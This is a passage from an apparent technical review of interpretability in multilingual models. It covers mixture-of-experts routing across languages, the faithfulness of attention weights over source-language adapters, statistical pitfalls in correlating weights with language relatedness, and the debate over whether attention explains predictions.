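Koishekenov and colleagues also took the most important quarter of the experts for each of 12 translation directions and measured the overlap between these sets, meaning the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In the decoder, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.87 for directions with the same target language and 0.13 to 0.39 for directions with different ones. French and Asturian, both Romance languages, had overlaps of 0.31 to 0.39, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for French and Korean. But Urdu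 and Korean, which are unrelated, had overlaps nearly as high, at 0.30 to 0.37. Both put the verb last, and neither uses the Latin script.

The importance scores identify experts that matter for translation. Removing 80% of the experts, chosen separately for each source and target language, lowered the average translation score across 53 languages only from 36.8 to 36.6. Removing the same 80% for every language lowered it to 35.3, which is below the 35.8 that a much smaller model without experts scored.

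### Relatedness, script and accuracy

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared routing in four general language models: OLMoE, Qwen3, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS. They ran the models on translations of the same passages and averaged the router's weights over each passage, which gives the share of the weight that each expert received. They then measured how far these shares, P, differ from the English ones, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

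JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) adds up P · log₂(P/M) over all the experts. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two languages have no experts in common. For shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) it is 0.5. Bandarkar and colleagues also adjust it so that they can compare layers in which the router spreads its weight more or less widely.

For most languages, routing differs most from English in the first and last layers and is more similar in between. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, shows this pattern only for a few languages, such as French and Chinese. The more a language's routing differs from English in the middle layers, the worse a model tends to be at answering questions about the passages in that language. This correlation is between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE but only between −0.60 and −0.40 in GPT-OSS. If it was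 calculated over the 12 languages that Bandarkar and colleagues selected for their main analysis, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.83 to 0.10, so the weaker values could be due to chance.

Related languages have more similar routing. Bengali's routing, for example, is closer to that of Assamese than to that of French, even in the middle layers. But Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that relatedness explains only a small part of the pattern. When they measured divergence from Chinese or French instead of English, the plots looked much the same. If relatedness were the main factor, changing the reference language should have changed which languages were close to it.

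The last layers group languages more clearly. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared how often Qwen3 uses each expert in its final layer for 13 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They found blocks of languages that share a family or a script, such as Russian with Ukrainian and Chinese with Japanese. The two influences are hard to separate with this selection, because Russian and Ukrainian share both, as do Spanish and Portuguese. Chinese and Japanese share characters but not ancestry, which favours script as the explanation. A pair like Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but written in different scripts, would have been more informative, but the selection has none.

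Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, made the comparison that comes closest to the ZGUL correlations. They trained OLMoE further on equal amounts of text in seven languages, then measured the divergence between the final-layer routing of 14 languages. They compared it with several measures of similarity, using rank correlations:

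| Measure | Correlation with routing divergence |
|---|---|
| Shared word pieces | −0.56 |
| Geography (lang2vec) | 0.46 |
| Phonology (lang2vec) | 0.36 |
| Syntax (lang2vec) | 0.30 |
| Family (lang2vec) | 0.11 |

(The correlation for shared word pieces is negative because more overlap goes with less divergence. The lang2vec correlations are positive, presumably because they use distances.)

Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their word pieces and have very similar routing. The overlap is probably so high because OLMoE's vocabulary, designed for English, breaks Devanagari text into very short pieces. English and Dutch are both Germanic, but they share only 9% of their word pieces and their routing differs considerably. Hindi and Marathi are also close relatives, so we can't tell from this pair alone whether ancestry or shared text matters more, but across all 14 languages, family hardly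 predicts routing.

The pattern also depends on training. Before the additional training, OLMoE's final layer separated English from the other languages but barely distinguished those languages from one another. Groups such as Czech with Slovak, or Finnish with Estonian, became distinct only afterwards.

All these results are averages over many sentences. They show that models process related languages alike, at least where the languages also share a script or vocabulary, but not that any weight explains a given prediction. Even when two languages have the same routing pattern, the answer to a particular question may depend on what the experts compute or on the attention layers. The results also do not show how much the routing itself matters. Experiments that change the routing test this directly.

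### Disabling experts

Chen and colleagues looked for experts in Qwen3 that serve mainly one language. For each language, they took the 15 experts that a layer uses most and kept those with over 40% of their usage across ten languages coming from that language. They then stopped the router from selecting these experts, in five layers at a time, while the model solved mathematics problems in that language. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the share of responses in the right language.

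| Layers changed | Average of eight languages | Bengali | Swahili | French | Right language (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.8 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 90.9 |
| First five | 73.1 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 87.2 | 92.0 |
| Five in the middle | 83.6 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| Last five | 78.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 88.0 | 56.9 |

Disabling the experts in the first layers often made the model misinterpret problems in Bengali and Swahili. With those in the last layers disabled, the model still solved French problems, but the share of its responses in French fell from 88% to 3.6%. Disabling experts in the middle layers had little effect, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these layers work independently of language. The effect may be small partly because few experts in the middle layers meet the 40% threshold, so fewer were disabled.

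Disabling one language's experts usually had little effect on the other languages, but Bengali and Swahili were an exception. Disabling the Bengali experts in the first layers lowered accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 34.4%, and disabling the Swahili experts lowered accuracy in Bengali from 84.8% to 72.8%. Relatedness does not explain this shared dependence, since Bengali is an Indo-Aryan language and Swahili a Bantu one, and they use different scripts. They are the two low-resource languages in the test, so the model may rely on the same few experts for languages it has seen little of.

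### Steering the router

Bandarkar and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by making the routing more like English. They identified experts that a model uses more for English mathematics or medicine than for general English text, then raised the router's scores for those experts while the model worked in other languages. In the mild version, the new score for expert k is

z′ₖ = zₖ + 0.5 · s

where zₖ is the old score and s is the standard deviation of the scores of all the experts. In the strong version, the expert gets the highest score, so the layer always uses it. They changed only the middle layers, and only 2 to 23 experts per model.

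| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 68.9 → 71.5 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

These are averages over 10 languages for mathematics and 14 for medicine, without English. Results vary by language. GPT-OSS gained 9.6 points in Swahili mathematics, while Qwen3 lost 4.4 in Thai. Extending the changes slightly beyond the middle layers made the models worse. This supports the idea that the middle layers are where languages can share experts, and it shows that the router's weights affect the output. But Bandarkar and colleagues adjusted the choice of experts and the strength of the change for each model and task, which may have inflated the gains.

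Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3 towards the routing of either English or Chinese. If relatedness matters for the output, each language should gain more from its closer relative. They report the change in accuracy on mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Steering towards | Bengali | Swahili | French | Spanish | Japanese | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.8 | +7.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
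| Chinese | −1.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

The table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the gains depend strongly on how close the languages are. German, the closest relative of English in the test, gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese. Swahili, which shares a script with English but no ancestry, gained by far the most. Without Swahili, the average gain from English falls to 0.8 points. All the scores are multiples of 0.8, which fits a test of 125 problems, so the advantage of Chinese over English for Japanese is probably a single problem. Chen and colleagues also report the results for the steering strength that worked best.

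The method of Bandarkar and colleagues did less well on other models. In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on three tasks and six languages, with average gains of only 0.1 to 0.3 points. They got better results by changing the routing during training. They collected problems that a model solves in English but not in the target language, then trained the model on the target language with a penalty for routing these problems differently from their English versions. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over ordinary training on the same data.

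Deng and colleagues also tried other reference languages for mathematics in Japanese. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the gain over ordinary training was 3.1 points with English as the reference, 1.7 with Chinese and 1.2 with Spanish. With Qwen1.5-MoE, it was 4.3 points with English, 2.2 with Spanish and 1.5 with French. None of these languages is related to Japanese. English helped both models most, and both also solved the most problems in English. Deng and colleagues therefore link the gain to how much better the model is at the task in the reference language.

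Their measurements of expert overlap also support this. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite's middle layers, the sets of experts used especially for mathematics in English, Chinese and Spanish have an average overlap of 0.46. For mathematics and general knowledge, both in English, the overlap is 0.05, about what choosing experts at random would give.

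## What a high, zero or negative correlation can show

Treating a high correlation between attention weights and relatedness as evidence of how a tagger works assumes that (1) a source's weight reflects how much its module contributes to the output, (2) this contribution reflects how useful the source is for the target language, and (3) the useful sources are the related ones. The correlation test compares only weights and relatedness, without measuring contribution or usefulness.

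Faithfulness depends only on whether each source language's weight reflects its contribution to the tagger's output. The weights can therefore be faithful even if the tagger relied on unsuitable sources, and weights that look sensible to a linguist can still be misleading if they don't reflect those contributions.

### Correlation is not transitive

Two measures can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. *Footprints of Middle Ages Kingdoms Are Still Visible* reports that places in Spain that are farther apart differ more in language (r = 0.60) and in surnames (r = 0.28), but that the linguistic and surname differences do not correlate significantly with each other.

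Suppose weights correlate with relatedness at a, and usefulness correlates with relatedness at b. The correlation between weights and usefulness can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If attention has a positive correlation a with relatedness, and relatedness has a positive correlation b with usefulness, then attention is certain to correlate positively with usefulness only if a² + b² is more than 1. FUSION's correlation between attention and relatedness for the Slavic languages was 0.85, and Blaschke and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 between syntactic similarity and usefulness in the same task, part-of-speech tagging. With these figures, the correlation between attention and usefulness could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.80. The figures come from different languages and slightly different measures, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that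 attention can have a correlation of 0.85 with relatedness without being higher for more useful languages.

A very high correlation between attention weights and relatedness can be a reason to doubt that the attention is faithful. Weights that matched usefulness perfectly would correlate with relatedness as strongly as usefulness does. If the correlation with relatedness is 0.37 for usefulness but 0.85 for the weights, the tagger may be responding to something else that related languages share. Or relatedness may predict usefulness better in this group of source languages than it does on average, which is likely when one source, such as English, is much more distant than the others.

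### From weight to contribution

In this invented example, a tagger has adapters for three source languages. Each adapter adds a single number, its correction, to the output of the pretrained layer.

| Source | Relatedness | Weight | Correction | Weight × correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest relative | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| More distant relative | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated language | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

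The weights have a correlation of 0.99 with relatedness, which suggests that the tagger relies mainly on the closest relative. But that language's adapter supplies only 0.03 of the total correction of 0.43, or 7%, so removing it would hardly change the output. The contributions in the last column have a correlation of −0.25 with relatedness.

A model could learn to behave like this because softmax weights must add up to 1, so it can't give every adapter a weight of zero. When a word needs no correction, the model can instead put most of the weight on an adapter whose output is close to zero.

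Something similar happens with word-level attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, the English counterpart of mBERT. It often gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, although earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. To explain this, Kobayashi and colleagues write the output of attention as a sum with one term for each input:

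output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + …, where f(x) = (xW_V + b)W_O

α is the attention weight, W_V and the constant b turn an input x into its value, and the layer then applies the matrix W_O to give the transformed value f(x). An input's contribution is measured by ‖αf(x)‖, the weight times the length of f(x). For the separator, weights and lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so short vectors largely cancelled the large weights. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The lengths also varied fairly little, with a standard deviation of about 22% of their mean, so for most words the weight is probably a fair guide to the contribution.

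They also used both measures to match words in a German-to-English translation model, pairing each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. These error rates were measured against a set of correct word pairs, so they show that the contributions are more plausible than the weights but support their faithfulness only indirectly. The better evidence for faithfulness is that the contribution measure accounts for the harmless changes to the separator's weights.

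If every value includes the residual from the pretrained layer, one has to subtract it before applying this measure to adapters, since the weights don't affect it. Otherwise the lengths are nearly the same for all adapters, and the contributions just follow the weights again. In the invented example, adding a residual of 10 to each value would give contributions of 6.03, 3.30 and 1.10.

In ZGUL, a source's contribution also depends on the linear layer that merges the two attention networks. Suppose, in simplified form, that this layer multiplies the FUSION sum by 1 and the LANG2VEC sum by 0.1, and that every adapter has a value of 1:

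| Source | FUSION weight | LANG2VEC weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27 |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51 |
| English | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 |

Bengali has by far the largest LANG2VEC weight in this invented case but contributes the least. If the multipliers were 1 and −1, a source with equal weights in both networks would contribute nothing.

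Kobayashi and colleagues face the same problem with attention heads. They add up a word's terms over all heads before measuring the length, so that opposing terms can cancel. For ZGUL, one could similarly combine each source's FUSION and LANG2VEC terms after the linear layer's multiplication and measure the length of the result. Rathore and colleagues released their trained models, so other researchers could compute this length. It would still describe only one layer at a time, and later layers may not use what an earlier one contributes.

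### From contribution to usefulness

A large contribution can also work against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its original prediction. Its confidence rose for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. If the direction of the effect were random, each figure would be about 50%.

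Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, was about as unreliable in this test, because neither a weight nor a length can be negative. The failures fell to 2%, 3% and 6% when Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, which indicates whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower the model's confidence.

A source adapter could also have a large weight and a large correction but push the tagger away from the tag it finally chooses. The source could still be useful, because lowering the tagger's confidence in that tag helps if the tag is wrong. Measuring usefulness therefore requires correct tags for text in the target language.

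### Faithful weights with a low or negative correlation

In a second invented example, the closest relative's adapter is badly trained, perhaps because little text was available. All three corrections have the same size, so the weights accurately reflect the contributions.

| Source | Relatedness | Accuracy with this adapter alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest relative | 0.60 | 42% | 0.05 |
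| More distant relative | 0.35 | 58% | 0.45 |
| Unrelated language | 0.10 | 64% | 0.50 |

The tagger rightly gives the bad adapter little weight. Its weights correlate at 0.99 with accuracy but at −0.91 with relatedness. By Rathore and colleagues' definition, these weights would not be interpretable, although they correctly show which adapters the tagger relies on and which ones work.

A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret when the sources barely differ in relatedness. In the ZGUL experiment, the relatedness scores range only from 0.17 to 0.25 for Luo and from 0.22 to 0.27 for Hausa. English scores 0.27 for Hausa and Amharic 0.24, even though Amharic is the closest relative by descent. A tagger that favoured Amharic over English because Amharic and Hausa share ancestry would therefore lower the correlation.

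Errors in the relatedness scores usually pull the correlation towards zero as well. The syntactic similarities from Grambank and lang2vec correlate at only 0.61. If both measure the same underlying similarity with equally large, independent errors, weights that followed the true similarity perfectly would have a correlation of √0.61, or 0.78, with either.

Finally, equal weights can be faithful, but if a tagger gives all its sources exactly the same weight, r is undefined because its formula divides by zero. If the weights differ by tiny random amounts, r can take any value.

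### Other explanations for a high correlation

The model and the relatedness scores may draw on the same information, as LANG2VEC and syntactic similarity do. A researcher can reduce this overlap by computing relatedness from a separate source, or test its effect by giving the model shuffled features and checking whether the correlation disappears.

**Language identification.** A model can learn which language a text resembles without learning which source language helps with the task, as the gate in MAN-MoE may have done. *Rediscovering the Slavic Continuum in Representations Emerging from Neural Models* (2020) describes a network trained only to identify spoken Slavic languages. The distances between its language vectors still reflected how similar the languages sound to people and correlated strongly with geographic distance.

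**Vocabulary and script.** Related languages often share words as well as grammar. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) compares the word pieces of 49 languages written in the Latin script and reports a correlation of 0.33 between vocabulary distance and distance in the family tree. That link is too weak to produce a correlation of 0.85 by itself, but script could add a lot in a group like ZGUL's Indo-Aryan one, where the sources use four scripts.

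**One distant source.** Suppose the relatedness scores are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, and the weights are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The tagger gives the closest language less weight than the second closest, but r is still 0.94 because both get much more weight than the distant language. With more than three sources, one can recalculate r without the distant one.

Averaging attention over all word pieces can hide how a tagger handles names, because most words in named-entity recognition are not part of a name. Suppose that names make up 10% of the word pieces, and that a tagger gives Bengali a weight of 0.15 on names and 0.65 on everything else. The average is 0.60, which looks like strong reliance on Bengali, but on names the tagger relies mainly on other sources. Comparing the weights on names with those on other words would reveal this.

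### Ancestry or grammar

Researchers faced this problem with learned language vectors before source weights. A language vector is a list of numbers that a multilingual model learns for each language. Models often learn similar vectors for related languages, and some researchers have used the vectors to reconstruct language family trees.

Bjerva, Östling and colleagues (2019), in *What do Language Representations Really Represent?*, asked whether such vectors reflect ancestry or something correlated with it. They used European Parliament speeches translated into English from other languages. A speech translated from Czech might still have traces of Czech grammar. They trained an LSTM to predict these texts, with a separate vector for each original language. In some versions they replaced the words with grammatical labels, so that the model couldn't use the topics that speakers from a particular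 country tend to discuss.

The vectors produced reasonable family trees. The error compared with an accepted tree was 0.32 for the version trained on grammatical relations, against 0.72 for random trees. Bjerva and colleagues then compared the distances between vectors with three other distances:

- genetic distance, from the lengths of the branches between two languages in the family tree
- geographic distance between the places where people speak them
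- structural distance, from how often each of 8,607 types of grammatical link occurs in a collection of analysed sentences

The vectors correlated most strongly with structural distance. Bjerva and colleagues also used an algorithm that looks for correlations remaining when other variables are held constant. It linked the vectors to structural distance but not to genetic distance. The researchers conclude that ancestry is a confounding factor, and that related languages have similar vectors largely because their grammars are similar.

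The conclusion about ancestry is persuasive as a warning, but the causal analysis has weaknesses. The family tree has only 17 languages, and the algorithm treats the pairs among them as independent. It found a link with the model trained on raw text but not with the models trained on grammatical labels, which is surprising if grammar is the explanation.

Closely related languages can differ in grammar. Bjerva and colleagues mention Gagauz, which is closely related to Turkish but has recently diverged from it in syntax. They expect Turkish to be a poor model for Gagauz in syntactic tasks. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) gives Norwegian and Icelandic as another example. Both descend from Old West Norse, but Norwegian lacks Icelandic's case system. Rathore and colleagues average genetic and syntactic similarity, so we cannot tell from their score which of the two a tagger follows.

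Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, tested whether a simple classifier could predict a grammatical feature, such as the order of verb and object, from a language's vector. They used vectors for up to 1,295 languages, mostly trained on Bible translations. A classifier trained on German might get Dutch right just because the two languages have similar words. They therefore trained the classifier only on languages from other families and other parts of the world that had no known contact with the test language.

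When related languages were excluded from the training data, most of the vectors did little better than chance. Vectors built only from word lists had done well when related languages were allowed, but no longer did. Only a model trained to predict whole words clearly encoded word order, with an F1 of about 90 for the order of verb and object.

Another model scored around 70 although it was trained only on the forms of individual nouns and had never seen a sentence. Östling and Kurfalı found that the classifier was detecting whether a language uses prefixes or suffixes, which tends to go with the order of verb and object. Source weights could similarly correlate with relatedness by tracking another property that tends to go with it.

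### Why language pairs are not independent

Statisticians call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who observed that cultures can be similar because of borrowing or common descent. If the tagger gives Russian a high weight for three Slavic targets because of a feature they all inherited from the same ancestor, the three weights reflect a single fact.

Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, show how easily correlations can mislead. The correlation they found between linguistic diversity and traffic accidents survived controls for many other factors. They also found that countries where people eat more chocolate have more serial killers and rampage killers. *From Text to Thought* describes a more serious case. Psychologists had often cited a link between the prevalence of disease and political conservatism, but it stopped being significant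 once researchers took language families and regions into account.

Pairs of languages add a second kind of dependence, because every language appears in several pairs. A Mantel test deals with this by shuffling whole languages instead of pairs. It computes the correlation between two tables of distances, then shuffles the language names in one table and recomputes the correlation, often 999 times. The p-value is the share of all these correlations, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

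For source weights, one can test a correlation's significance by shuffling the names of the sources in the relatedness table, using the same order for every target. Three sources have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or 0.17. Even a perfect correlation in ZGUL's Germanic or Slavic group would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With four sources, the lowest p-value is 1/24, or 0.04.

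Shuffling the targets instead tests whether the weights change appropriately from one target to the next. The six African targets can be ordered in 720 ways, which is enough for a meaningful test. The Slavic targets can be ordered in only 24 ways. Old East Slavic and Old Church Slavonic also have the same relatedness scores, so swapping them does not change the result, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08.

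A Mantel test does not remove confounding. If a tagger weights sources by script, and related languages share scripts, the test will still find a significant correlation between attention and relatedness. Shuffling also breaks up language families, so the test compares the real data with tables that lack their family structure, which can make results look more significant than they are.

Partial correlation addresses confounding more directly. It estimates the correlation between x and y that remains after accounting for z:

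r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose that weights correlate with relatedness at 0.67 and with shared script at 0.80, and that relatedness and shared script correlate at 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.67 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.07, and the partial correlation between weights and relatedness, controlling for script, is 0.18. In this invented case, script accounts for most of the apparent effect of relatedness.

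The method can only account for factors that someone has measured well. It can also remove too much. Related languages share words because they inherited them, so controlling for shared words removes one way relatedness could help.

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) addresses both problems in one regression. It compares 81 languages, which form 3,240 pairs, by how mBERT and XLM-R represent the relations among 196 basic concepts in each language. The regression includes both geographic and genealogical distance, and gives each language its own term so that one unusual language doesn't count as 80 separate pieces of evidence.

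Less closely related languages differed more in all four groups of concepts and in both models, even after accounting for geography. Geographic distance had a consistent effect only for social and cultural concepts. However, Wang, Qin and Liu calculate genealogical distance from the forms of basic words, which the models also process. As they acknowledge, the two sets of data overlap, so the result could partly reflect shared vocabulary.

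*Solving Galton's problem* recommends, among other methods, comparing pairs of sister languages. Sisters inherited the same features from their common ancestor, so any difference between them must have arisen since they split. One could apply this to source weights by choosing closely related targets that differ in one respect, such as script, and checking whether the weights differ accordingly. Each pair of sisters would count as one observation.

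### The case for the test

Despite these problems, the correlation test has two advantages. Linguists compiled the relatedness data without reference to any tagger, so nobody can adjust it to suit the attention weights. The test also includes every language pair, whereas someone reading a chart may notice the sensible weights and overlook the odd ones.

A high correlation can also rule out chance, given enough target languages. If a tagger chose among four sources at random, independently for each target, it would give the closest relative the highest weight for all ten targets about once in a million attempts (1/4¹⁰). If the ten targets came from only two families, and the tagger treated all the languages in a family alike, the probability would be 1/16. The number of families therefore matters more than the number of targets.

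There was also good reason to expect the correlation before anyone measured it, because related languages tend to be better sources, at least for parsing. Roberts and Winters consider a correlation more valuable when it tests an existing theory and the researchers have controlled for alternatives. They recommend using such correlations to generate hypotheses to test in experiments.

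## Experiments that alter attention over words

In the best-known experiments on word-level attention, researchers take a trained classifier, change its attention weights or its input, and measure how much the prediction changes. Most of the early studies, from 2019, used LSTMs. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language tasks, so the studies' numerical results are now mainly of historical interest. But the methods are still in use, and several would also work on attention weights over source languages.

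### Attention and other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested classifiers in which an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A final layer then makes the prediction from the attention-weighted sum of these vectors. In seven of the tasks, the classifier chose between two answers, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a hospital discharge summary describes a patient with diabetes. The other tasks were question answering and natural language inference.

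They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and they used two. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is removed from the text. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is based on the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Ignoring ties, that share is (1 + τ)/2, so τ is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

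| Task | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Where there are several classes, the table gives the range of the class averages. Attention and gradient ranked just over two thirds of the word pairs in the same order for film reviews, but only 54% to 57% for posts about hockey or baseball, which is hardly better than chance.

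The last column gives results for a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Attention agreed with the gradient much better in this network, on about 83% of the pairs in film reviews. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's point about vectors that carry information from the rest of the text, as an LSTM's do.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out importance is the ground truth about a model, and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But noise should affect all the comparisons alike, and the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The test has the same form as correlating source weights with relatedness, but gradients and leave-one-out importance both come from the model's behaviour, so the result is evidence about faithfulness and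 not just plausibility.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. In one version, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small, even when a single word had held most of the weight. For one unfavourable film review, it was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But shuffling changed the predictions a lot for patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these patients' summaries are nearly conclusive.

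In the other version, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69 when calculated with natural logarithms. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In the film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the alternative weights emphasised "was" and gave the same output. The two words can't both be mainly responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either of them would be misleading.

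Some of this is simple arithmetic. If new weights β replace the original weights α, the weighted sum changes by

(β₁ − α₁)h₁ + (β₂ − α₂)h₂ + …

where h₁ is the vector for the first word. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so anything that all the vectors have in common cancels out. Suppose the final layer would score three words at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted score is 2.01, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. With the weights in reverse order the score is 1.95, and the probability is still 0.88. An LSTM can easily produce vectors this similar, because each of them contains information about the whole text. In that case no set of weights explains much.

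### Removing words until the prediction changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights reflect the importance of the vectors that reach the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. Their models classified questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating, with five or ten classes. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so they again summed to 1. For example, removing the first of three vectors with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

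Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. For 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the class predicted by their main models, whose last attention layer weights whole sentences. They think this is partly because several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify its class.

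They also removed items one after another, in order of attention weight, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranked the items well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random order, the order of the gradient for each attention weight, and the order of the weight multiplied by that gradient. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order but often needed more than the gradient order. In all 16 models whose encoder mixes information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of these models, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts.

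When a recurrent encoder read the whole text, changing the predicted class often required removing a large share of the words. Someone who looked only at the few highlighted words would have missed much of what supported the prediction. Encoders that mix in only each word's nearest neighbours required far fewer removals. Models without an encoder required fewer still, and in these models attention did at least as well as the gradient. Both teams therefore found attention most informative when each vector still represented a single word.

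### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the trained part of the model that computes the weights and chosen new weights separately for every text, without showing that any working model would produce such weights. An explanation also doesn't have to be unique. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result.

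They proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks, with the same kind of LSTM. For three of the tests, these are the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
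| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The first test checks whether a model needs attention at all. Fixing the weights at equal values lowered the score by 0.07 on the diabetes task, but by less than 0.01 on two tasks with news articles and newsgroup posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those two tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the task with sentences from film reviews as a borderline case, although the score there also fell by only 0.009.

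They then trained the LSTM eight times from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary between equally good models. The weights hardly varied for sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these patients.

The third test imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simple network that processes every word separately. In all four tasks, this network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that they are faithful, however, because they could mark the right words even if the LSTM's own predictions hardly depended on those weights. Similarly, weights over source languages could favour useful languages without having much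 effect on a model's predictions.

Finally, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the first with different attention. Its training minimises

difference in predictions − λ · (difference in attention)

so a larger λ pushes the attention further away. This worked to a considerable extent. Adversaries whose attention diverged from the original by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a possible 0.69, gave outputs that differed by only 0.014 to 0.036, and their F1 scores were about as good. The divergence came at a higher cost in changed predictions than in the separate searches for each text. When the researchers used weights from adversaries to guide the simple network, it did much worse in three of the four tasks.

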